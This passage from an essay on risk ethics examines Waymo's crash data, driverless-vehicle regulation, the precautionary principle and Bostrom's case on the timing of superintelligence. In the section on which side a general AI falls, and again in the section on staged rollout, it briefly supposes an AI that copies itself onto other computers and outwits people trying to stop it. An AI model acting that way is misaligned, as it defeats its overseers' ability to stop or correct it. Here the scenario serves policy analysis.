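A hot spot in a fleet is a mild form of correlated failure, since Waymo's August release gave the whole driverless fleet the same faulty behavior. But shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo could replace the faulty release in every car within two weeks, whereas nobody can correct a fault in all human drivers that quickly.

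None of these incidents comes close to canceling an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but a council can use them to identify restrictions that give up little of the safety benefit. Keeping the cars away from flooded roads, for example, removes few miles of driving and so gives up few of the lives that the cars would save. But none of Koopman's eight conditions directly limits p, the yearly chance of a catastrophe in the worked example. Conditions about hot spots work best on faults that have already occurred at least once.

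### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

In Koopman's second hypothetical case, about the distribution of harm, affluent people ride in robotaxis and face no risk of death, while the risk to poorer people on foot triples. Pedestrian deaths would rise from the 2022 figure of 7,522 to about 22,600. If nobody else died on the roads, total deaths would still fall by more than 17,000. Koopman asks how the pedestrians would feel about that.

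The pedestrians in Koopman's case would have a complaint even though the riders gain more than the pedestrians lose. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, but allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social practice that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Ordinary driving more or less qualifies, because drivers endanger one another and all get to travel. Koopman's pedestrians face three times the danger and get no rides, so the practice doesn't work to their advantage.

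Contractualists reach a similar result by asking whether one could justify a policy to each person separately, without adding up the benefits to others. Any change in who drives will change who dies, so some people will die in robotaxi crashes who would have lived if human drivers had stayed. But if the cars lower everyone's risk of death beforehand, each person had reason to accept them, including those who later die in a crash. The policy becomes hard to justify only when it raises some people's risk. Even then, one has to decide which groups count, because a fine enough division of the population will always find someone who is worse off, such as people who live next to a robotaxi depot.

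By the company's figures, Waymo's fleet is very different from the one in Koopman's case. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that, when announcing the recall, Waymo cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That is a reduction of about 92%, larger than the one for injury crashes in general. If this holds up, pedestrians benefit from the cars without riding in them. Some smaller group, such as construction workers on freeways or children getting off buses, could still face a higher risk. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a Santa Monica school on January 23, 2026 (NHTSA (2026)), though a single case is weak evidence about a rate.

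Consent is more difficult because a city can't ask every pedestrian for permission, but public bodies can agree or refuse on people's behalf if they have the power. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during usual student pickup and drop-off times, according to a letter to the company from Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo replied that its software fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service.

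Waymo could have argued, perhaps correctly, that human drivers would take over some of those trips and that they pass school buses too, but the people responsible for the children at risk could neither check that argument nor stop the cars. The January incident came about a month later. A pause of a few hours a day would have cost Waymo some fares and, by its own safety figures, might have led to a few more crashes in the city. That seems a modest sacrifice for giving the district a say.

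### What the law requires

In 2017 a German federal ethics commission concluded that the state should license automated cars only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers, a condition known as a positive risk balance. It accepted that some unavoidable risk would remain. The commission also limited how far harms to different people could be added together. It wrote that, in unavoidable crashes, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

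Germany's later regulation on driverless vehicles, the AFGBV, is less consistent. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points to two of its clauses. One prohibits driverless operation from endangering life and limb, and the other requires officials to revoke a permit if it emerges that such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, these clauses forbid driverless cars. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of at least one such crash is 49% within a million miles and 99.9% within ten million. A car a thousand times safer would still have about a 17% chance of one over the distance Waymo has already driven.

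Stopping the car doesn't help much because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, a state of minimal risk still carries some risk. The regulation also requires operators to remove a vehicle from traffic immediately if its "risk minimal state", typically a controlled stop, creates a hazard.

Other clauses are more realistic. One allows the level of danger typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for tests to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. So the regulation contains three standards: no hazard, no worse than people, and better than people. Nolte and colleagues warn that companies can't be sure which one applies, and that it may take court cases to find out, though they don't claim that officials apply the strictest one literally.

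The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be "acceptably safe". Ministers must write principles under which the cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. If, hypothetically, those drivers did 5% of the driving and caused half the crashes, careful drivers would crash at about 53% of the average rate. A car that was 10% safer than average, the threshold in RAND's model, would then crash 71% more often than careful drivers. The Act also calls for road safety in Great Britain to be better with the cars than without them, which is close to Koopman's condition about transport as a whole.

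The United Nations uses a similar comparison. Its earlier Regulation No. 157, which covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over, defines a risk as unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a competent and careful driver. One could read "overall" as allowing lower risk to passengers to offset higher risk to pedestrians, which Koopman wants to prevent.

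In June 2026 UN delegates approved broader rules for automated driving. The cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting on them once they are on the road (UN News (2026)). The main text, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated July 28 gives governments six months to object (United Nations (2026)), so it can be adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest.

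Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the central requirement of the new rules as a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules set no number that a car has to reach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed amendment to the UN guidance that would leave manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful human driver would do, with no method presumed better than another. Officials would then have to decide whether the explanation is good enough and how much evidence to require.

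## The case for putting the burden of proof on new technology

Officials have to decide whether to approve a new technology even when they can't tell if the evidence is good enough. People who put the burden of proof on new technology think officials should refuse until its makers have shown that it is safe. In the worked example, a council that took this view would refuse to switch even if its best guess was that switching would save 30 lives a year.

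The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules of this kind, under which possible serious harm justifies restraint before anyone has proven the harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule. They would forbid any action that might severely harm the public until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and would require the action's proponents to supply the evidence. But they would apply the rule only where the harm could spread through a whole system and would be irreversible, as with the extinction of humanity.

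### Why averages mislead about ruin

*Ruin* is a loss from which there is no recovery. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets an entire fortune on a fair coin flip, tripling it on heads and losing it all on tails, which leaves nothing to bet with. Every bet is favorable on average, because a half chance of tripling the stake is worth 1.5 times the stake. After ten bets, the expected fortune is about 58 times the original, but only because the gambler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finishing with 59,049 times the original and otherwise finishes with nothing.

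A smaller chance of ruin leads to the same place more slowly. If each exposure carries a chance p of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of ruin somewhere in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Taleb and colleagues give the example of a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, which looks small by itself. The chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 such exposures, 9.5% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000. Anyone who finds one such risk reasonable has the same reason to accept the next, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

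That conclusion is too strong, because the formula keeps p fixed. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and engineers halve it every year after that. The chance of ruin over the whole future is then only about 2%. A risk that people take only once doesn't grow either. The argument does establish that someone who wants to run a small risk of ruin should have to explain what will stop the risks from accumulating.

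Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They count the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. But refusing a technology could also contribute to extinction by some unlikely route, for instance if the technology would have helped to stop a later pandemic. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and we couldn't use the calculation to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues do treat some natural risks as practically zero because life has survived them for billions of years, but this reasoning doesn't apply to man-made dangers that already exist. A more modest version of their argument seems right: losing everyone is much more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity, because the survivors of the smaller disaster can rebuild.

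The 5,000-death event in the worked example is not ruin in this sense, because the country would still exist afterwards and could take the technology out of use. This is true even though, at the break-even probability of 1.6%, the formula gives a 55% chance of at least one such event in fifty years. The ruin argument therefore doesn't show that expected harm is the wrong standard, though it may be wrong for other reasons, such as aversion to large disasters.

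### Which side a car, a drug and a general AI fall on

Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle only to risks where a few extreme events dominate the total harm and where the harm can spread. They think scientists can often tell whether harm could spread by studying how the parts of a system are connected, even when nobody can describe the particular disaster in advance. They would use cost-benefit analysis to decide about small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local and experts have studied the risks for a long time. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and which farmers grow as a single variety over huge areas.

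The test is weak on crops because a gene can spread across a continent without doing harm, so the ability to spread isn't enough. Somebody also has to give a reason to think that the result could be ruinous. Taleb and colleagues reply that a bad variety from traditional breeding tends to die out locally before it becomes common, whereas engineered crops don't go through that selection. This is a reason for slower and more varied planting, but it doesn't show that a modified tomato could destroy the food supply.

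The harm from a car crash stays local. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment, which doesn't cause anyone else to do the same. A driverless fleet can fail all at once, but the failure doesn't spread beyond the fleet, and people can switch the cars off. Driverless cars are therefore among the risks for which Taleb and colleagues recommend rigorous risk management and no presumption against use.

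The harm from most drugs is local too, since it falls on the people who take them and a recall ends the exposure. On this view, that includes even thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, and the painkiller Vioxx. The view also exempts vaccines, as well as antibiotics if their use stays limited. That limit makes sense because resistant bacteria can infect people who never took the drug.

A highly capable general AI could fall on either side. A system that only reads scans in one hospital is much like a drug, but one that could copy itself onto other computers and outwit the people trying to stop it might cause harm that spreads and can't be reversed. People who take that possibility seriously have already asked for a burden of proof. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organization concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published a call to prohibit superintelligence,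 meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

### Surgery or roulette

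The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Bostrom likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and the aging that kill most of them. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would give them 1,400, roughly what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy as long as

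(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the size of the prize. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would allow a risk of only 33%.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile until another year of research removes less danger than people face from dying in the meantime, which he sets at 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the best wait under his formula is about nine years, with a launch risk of 32%. If the risk falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is about seven years, with a launch risk of just under 10%.

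These calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. But about 240 million people would survive the first and could have children and rebuild, while the second would very probably leave nobody. An average over present lives misses the difference between a terrible loss and ruin, which is the difference Taleb and colleagues care about. Even if we count future people, the acceptable risk isn't zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought that selfish actors should accept even more.

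In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to the neglect of future generations and doubts that ordinary people would make Bostrom's trade. Haggstrom thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. That is a guess, and people's answers might change if they were old or ill. Haggstrom's objection about consent is harder to answer. Haggstrom grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population first. Bostrom's surgery analogy supports this demand, because a surgeon also has to ask the patient.

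Bostrom disclaims any particular policy conclusion. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not, all things considered, endorse the focus on existing people. Defenders of precaution still have to answer the paper's point that the situation without the new technology isn't safe either.

### Precaution against precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance at all. It forbids whatever might cause serious harm, but refusing to act can cause serious harm too, so it also forbids the refusal. A country that bans nuclear plants may burn more coal. When an agency demands more tests of a drug, some patients die without it. Sunstein thought people overlook this problem because they notice the dangers of acting more readily than the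 dangers of doing nothing.

Taleb and colleagues answer that their version of the precautionary principle applies only to global ruin, so it doesn't stop anyone from crossing the road. They welcome innovation whose failures stay small, because people can learn from those failures. This is a good answer for cars, but it means that opponents of driverless taxis can't use the ruin argument to keep the taxis out if Taleb and colleagues would leave the matter to ordinary risk management.

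Sunstein's objection also applies to technologies that could cause ruin, whenever refusing them carries a risk of ruin too. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself by other means, such as nuclear war. By the formula above, the chance over a thousand years is 63%. A one-time risk of 5% would be well worth taking if it removed the yearly danger, but foolish otherwise. Even a pause in AI development carries risk because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, a laboratory that stops building more capable systems still faces the hazard from those it already has. Extending the pause by a month is worthwhile only if the research done in that month removes more future danger than the month adds.

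When defenders of genetically modified crops appeal to famine, Taleb and colleagues face a version of this problem. They compare the appeal to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, and they add that governments have safer ways to reduce hunger, such as using less corn for fuel. Their reply depends on the second point, because if there were no safer way to feed people, the comparison with roulette would be as unfair as Bostrom thinks it is for AI. Whether to refuse a risky remedy depends on what else is available, and finding that out requires the kind of comparison that the strict principle was supposed to replace.

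### The reversal test

Some of the preference for established technology may be *status quo bias*, a preference for how things are merely because they are that way. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it. We ask people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they say yes, they ought to explain why the present level is the best one, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in proposals to raise human intelligence.

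Fewer people fail the test than one might expect when it is applied to the share of driving that machines do. Someone who wants no driverless cars would happily reduce the share to zero, so they are not oddly attached to today's level. Swapping the histories of the two technologies in the worked example is more revealing. In the swapped version, machines have always done the driving and kill 20 people a year in ordinary accidents. An inventor proposes letting people drive instead, which would kill 100 a year, but points out that human drivers will never all fail on the same day. A council seems unlikely to agree to this proposal.

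But the imaginary council, unlike the real one, has lived with its machines for generations and has some idea of how often they fail together. If it knew as little about p as the real council does, the inventor's proposal would look less absurd, because at p = 2% the human drivers would be safer. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs and uncertainty about risks can be legitimate reasons to keep the status quo. So a council may count its ignorance of a technology's tail risk as a reason against adopting it, but not the mere fact that the technology is new.

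### How much of the burden is left

A council can keep part of the demand for proof without the infinities or the bias. It has good reason to demand more evidence when a failure could spread or would be impossible to reverse, and to wait when waiting will teach it something. The committee in the first section was evenly split between p = 0.1% and p = 5%, so it had reason to keep the old technology. If a year's investigation could show which value is right, the committee would then choose the new technology, at 25 deaths a year, if p is 0.1%, or keep the old one, at 100, if p is 5%. The average is 62.5 deaths a year instead of 100, so the investigation would save an expected 37.5 lives a year. If nobody investigates, waiting gains nothing. If nobody has any way to meet the burden of proof, it is a ban, and the council should defend it as a ban.

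The party that refuses a new technology must also be able to keep the risk away. A city can do that with driverless taxis, because a faulty taxi in Phoenix doesn't endanger anyone in Boston. A country that refused to build superintelligence would still face danger from other countries' systems. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state would have an incentive to defect, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to challenge the assumption that pausing is against a state's interest.

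### What a small rollout buys

Some evidence comes only from use, and staged deployment is a way to collect it without committing everybody. In the worked example, suppose the council lets the new technology do 5% of the job. The old technology then kills 95 people a year and the new one kills 1 in ordinary accidents. If a disaster is proportional to the rollout, it kills 250 instead of 5,000. Expected deaths per year are

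95 + 1 + 250p

This is less than 100 when 250p is less than 4, so the break-even value of p is still 1.6%. The council has made both the worst case and the benefit twenty times smaller, and the technology now saves 4 lives in a year without a disaster. If the new technology was a bad bet on average before, it still is, though the stakes are smaller. The council does gain a chance to learn, and it could more easily survive a disaster.

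If the undecided committee runs 5% of the job with the new technology for a year, the expected number of deaths is 102.4, against 100 without it. Those 2.4 extra expected deaths are few compared with the 37.5 lives a year that the information is worth, if the rollout really does provide it. As with the Wuhan stoppage, engineers would get the information by tracing the causes of minor failures rather than by counting deaths.

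The assumption that a smaller rollout would mean a smaller disaster matters a great deal. The table keeps the death toll at full rollout fixed at 5,000 and varies only the toll at 5% rollout.

| How the disaster grows with the rollout | Deaths at 5% | Break-even p at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Full size from the start | 5,000 | 0.08% |
| In proportion | 250 | 1.6% |
| With the square of the rollout | 12.5 | 32% |
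| Only at full scale | 0 | None |

The top row describes harm that spreads by itself, such as a modified organism that escapes from one field or an AI that copies itself outside the one company using it. A small rollout doesn't limit this kind of harm, so the council would accept the entire tail risk for a twentieth of the benefit. Testing has to come before release, in conditions the organism or AI can't escape. Bostrom's advice for superintelligence, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is partly based on this idea. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest in the weeks and months after they have a finished system to examine but before anyone deploys it widely, and he favors a short pause then.

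Bostrom also models tests during the pause. With tests, the best plan is a rule for launching or waiting according to the results, rather than a fixed launch date. In the model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes a test 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart. A system with a 95% risk passes only 5% of the time. Such tests can therefore identify a terrible system without being able to certify a good one. Bostrom adds that they are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

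The main objection to staging, shown in the two bottom rows, is that some failures appear only at full scale. A few hundred stalled taxis are a nuisance, as when a power cut in San Francisco stranded many of Waymo's cars, but if every car in a city stalled, ambulances couldn't get through. A larger fleet is also a more attractive target for attackers, and once most people have stopped driving, there may be nobody to take over. In each case, a successful small rollout would give the council false confidence. Taleb and colleagues would expect this pattern because they think harm usually grows faster than its cause, just as one big stone injures a person more than the same weight of pebbles.

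A council can reduce this problem by expanding use in modest steps. If it doubles the rollout each time, it gets from 5% to full use in five steps and never has to predict the behavior of a fleet more than twice the size of one it has already observed. It can also limit how far a failure can spread, which Taleb and colleagues recommend for connected systems. If four companies with truly independent software each did a quarter of the driving, the worst single failure would kill 1,250 people instead of 5,000, though some failure would be about four times as likely. Like a staged rollout, this makes the worst case smaller without changing expected harm, but it still works once the technology does all the driving.

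### Permission limited by setting

Officials can also allow a technology in some places and not others, as California did with Waymo in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car was filmed trying to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. According to Potter, an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways". The cars kept running on city streets.

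Waymo had expanded in stages. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a process that includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads. The company began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. It suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into work zones, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed the rides later that year. The department's spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

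The order reverses the burden of proof for a single setting, where Waymo now has to show that its corrections work before its cars can return. California relied on a known fault that had returned after the company tried to fix it, in places where people work on foot beside fast traffic. The state didn't show that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do on freeways, and Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. This is a much better use of precaution than a general ban would have been, because it preserves the benefit on city streets, where the company has its long safety record.

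The restriction will lead some passengers to take a human-driven car on the freeway and others to spend longer on surface streets, where crashes are generally more frequent per mile. Nobody has published an estimate of how many injuries the restriction will cause or prevent. These drawbacks should be modest as long as the order is temporary, and Waymo can keep learning in the meantime because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

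The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. That was sensible because the fault was in software the cars share, so an incident in Burlingame is also evidence about a car in Phoenix. Before lifting the restriction, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable, and the published conditions include no threshold for reliability.

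## How strong the evidence is that learned systems beat humans on average

Waymo's cars have now driven too many miles on city streets for their low crash rate to be luck. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles and had 182 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance in the same places. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The cars had 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, but there are still too few deaths to compare separately.

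However, the figure of 1,023 crashes is an estimate, which Waymo's researchers calculated from police records of human driving using the method from their earlier journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Collecting more miles reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake in this human baseline.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, did the independent study that found 68% fewer crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started from the crashes that companies reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).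 To make the counts comparable, the three researchers read accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver aboard.

The result depends heavily on that judgment. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The cars' crash rate would be 83% higher than the human rate if all 372 were counted, but 88% lower if only the 25 that the researchers were sure about were counted.

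Only a very large error would reverse the finding, though. The cars would be as bad as human drivers if 203 of the 372 crashes were serious enough to report, which would mean the researchers had misjudged 139 of the 308 they set aside. They may have misjudged some, since the federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers classed as too minor. Across all companies, that makes about 180 crashes with police involvement, somewhat more than the 159 they counted. Police might also come to a small bump because a robotaxi is blocking the street. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would change the 68% to 64%.

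### Why the estimates differ

IIHS's 68% covers all police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's 82% covers only crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the 81% is based on 14 Waymo crashes and leaves out 7 more of unknown severity. If we include crashes of unknown severity for both Waymo and human drivers, the reduction is about 75%.

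The larger disagreement is over San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes. That estimate is based on 25 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. But the two sources' estimates of how dangerous human drivers are there also differ.

Waymo raises the police figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. If we make the same correction to IIHS's human rates, we get 1.96 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's baselines of 1.95 and 2.49. But in San Francisco the corrected IIHS rate is 1.87, while Waymo's baseline is 6.71.

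The two San Francisco figures cover different areas. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city during those years. Waymo gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and busy districts have more crashes. Waymo's method is better in principle, since a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the IIHS area doesn't match Waymo's. But the choice strongly affects the result, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the estimated 1,023 crashes that human drivers would have had. Using IIHS's rate for San Francisco lowers Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to 71%.

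In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, when human drivers would have had 1.9. Such a small sample is compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes to almost four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same places, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a council that wants to know what will happen if the cars replace some of today's traffic. But one might also want to know whether the cars are better than a good driver.

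Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) uses a crash near a Santa Monica school to show how much the choice of human standard matters. A child ran into the street from behind a parked SUV, and by Waymo's account the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child. The car did well compared with an alert person with ordinary reflexes, who would probably have hit the child harder. But a careful professional driver might already have been going slower because of the double-parked vehicles, the crossing guard and the children on the sidewalk. Changing Lanes favors this higher standard but acknowledges that it is hard to define in advance, and that after any crash it is easy to say the car should have been more careful.

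Nobody can compute a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. To match Waymo, their injury-crash rate would have to be 82% below the average. If they did 90% of the driving at that rate, they would have only 16% of the crashes, and everyone else would have to crash 47 times as often per mile as they do. Drunk and distracted driving is probably not that dangerous on average, so Waymo's cars are likely to be safer than attentive drivers too, though by less than 82%.

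Waymo's advantage over human drivers is only slightly smaller when the comparison is limited to people driving newer cars. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, studied liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90% (Waymo, 2024). These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general.

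The claims are a useful check because they don't come from the police or the federal crash reports. But a liability claim normally requires somebody to blame the insured driver, so a crash in which another car hits a Waymo waiting at a red light usually isn't counted. The study is therefore better evidence of who was responsible for crashes than of how often they happened.

The table applies some of these choices to Waymo's latest figures. It is a rough calculation from published rates and assumes that newer cars have a fifth fewer injury crashes, in line with the claims.

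| Human baseline | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| With IIHS's rate for San Francisco | 71% |
| With both of these changes | 57% |
| With both changes, and newer cars | 46% |

The last row deliberately favors human drivers by leaving out the correction for the many injury crashes that people don't report. Even so, the cars have only slightly more than half as many injury crashes as people do.

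Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in IIHS's sample. About 45% of the crashes with occupied cars caused an injury or were of unknown severity, compared with 19% of those with empty cars. If every car had carried someone and crashes had hurt people as often as they did in the occupied cars, the reduction of about 75% would shrink to about 66%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) made a similar comparison across all operators and found that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone gets hurt. A council might reasonably count having fewer people exposed to danger as a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of how well the cars drive.

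Waymo's airbag figures are probably its most trustworthy, because they avoid most of these problems. Its cars' airbags fire whether or not anybody is aboard, and the company makes no correction for unreported crashes. Its cars had 0.29 crashes that set off any vehicle's airbag per million miles, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, which is again 82% fewer. If people fail to report some of these crashes, the true advantage is larger.

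### The crashes that remain

The reduction in Waymo's injury crashes varies widely by kind of crash. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 2 that involved no other road user, where human drivers would have had 72. For rear-end crashes the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%. If Waymo had simply set its baseline too high, every kind of crash would look rarer by about the same factor.

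In most of the remaining crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while it waited at a stop sign or a light. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes across all driverless operators, the driverless car hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. Excluding Waymo, the figure is 14 per 100, but the sample is small enough that it could be as high as 45.

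Other drivers seem to hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit anyone else, which suggests that Waymos braking when they shouldn't isn't a large problem on average. Human drivers' 169 rear-end crashes count both the striking and the struck cars, so roughly 85 would involve a driver being struck from behind. If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88, another driver ran into the Waymo in about 79 of them. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from Waymos running into others less often.

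These findings rely on companies' own reports, which can mislead. In 26 cases, the recorded point of contact indicated that the driverless car was the one that hit the other. When Jang had a language model read the companies' written accounts of those cases, it identified the driverless car as the striking car in only 7. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded contact points instead of the written accounts.

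The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have helped cause without being hit or hitting anything. In October 2025, a routing error took a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The 82% excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway, but Waymo would also have excluded it on a city street because nothing hit the Waymo. This is fair, because police data don't count human drivers in the same position either. But if driverless cars stop in bad places more often than people do, the figures won't fully show it.

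### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile can make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. If a driverless car goes 100 miles and then collides with somebody outside its fleet, it has done as well as each of them, but comparing its one crash per 100 miles with their one per 200 makes it look twice as bad.

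This mistake is easy to make with national figures. Waymo cites 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right baseline. If someone used 1.9 instead, a fleet that was 44% safer than human drivers would appear no safer than they are.

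Comparisons of Tesla's robotaxis with human drivers seem to contain this error, among others. The robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. Fortune (2026) compared this with one crash every 500,000 miles for the average American and concluded that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often. It also gave a ratio of four, using Tesla's estimate that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Electrek, which made a similar comparison, describes the 500,000 miles as the distance between police-reported crashes. That is close to the national rate of one crash per 540,000 vehicle miles, but the average vehicle is in a crash about once every 304,000 miles. Correcting this error alone lowers the ratio from eight to about five.

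The comparison also counts every crash Tesla had to report, but only the human drivers' crashes that people reported to the police. The same method would make Waymo's cars look five times as dangerous as human drivers, because TechSpot gives a federal count of 1,267 Waymo crashes in about 125 million miles, or one every 99,000 miles.

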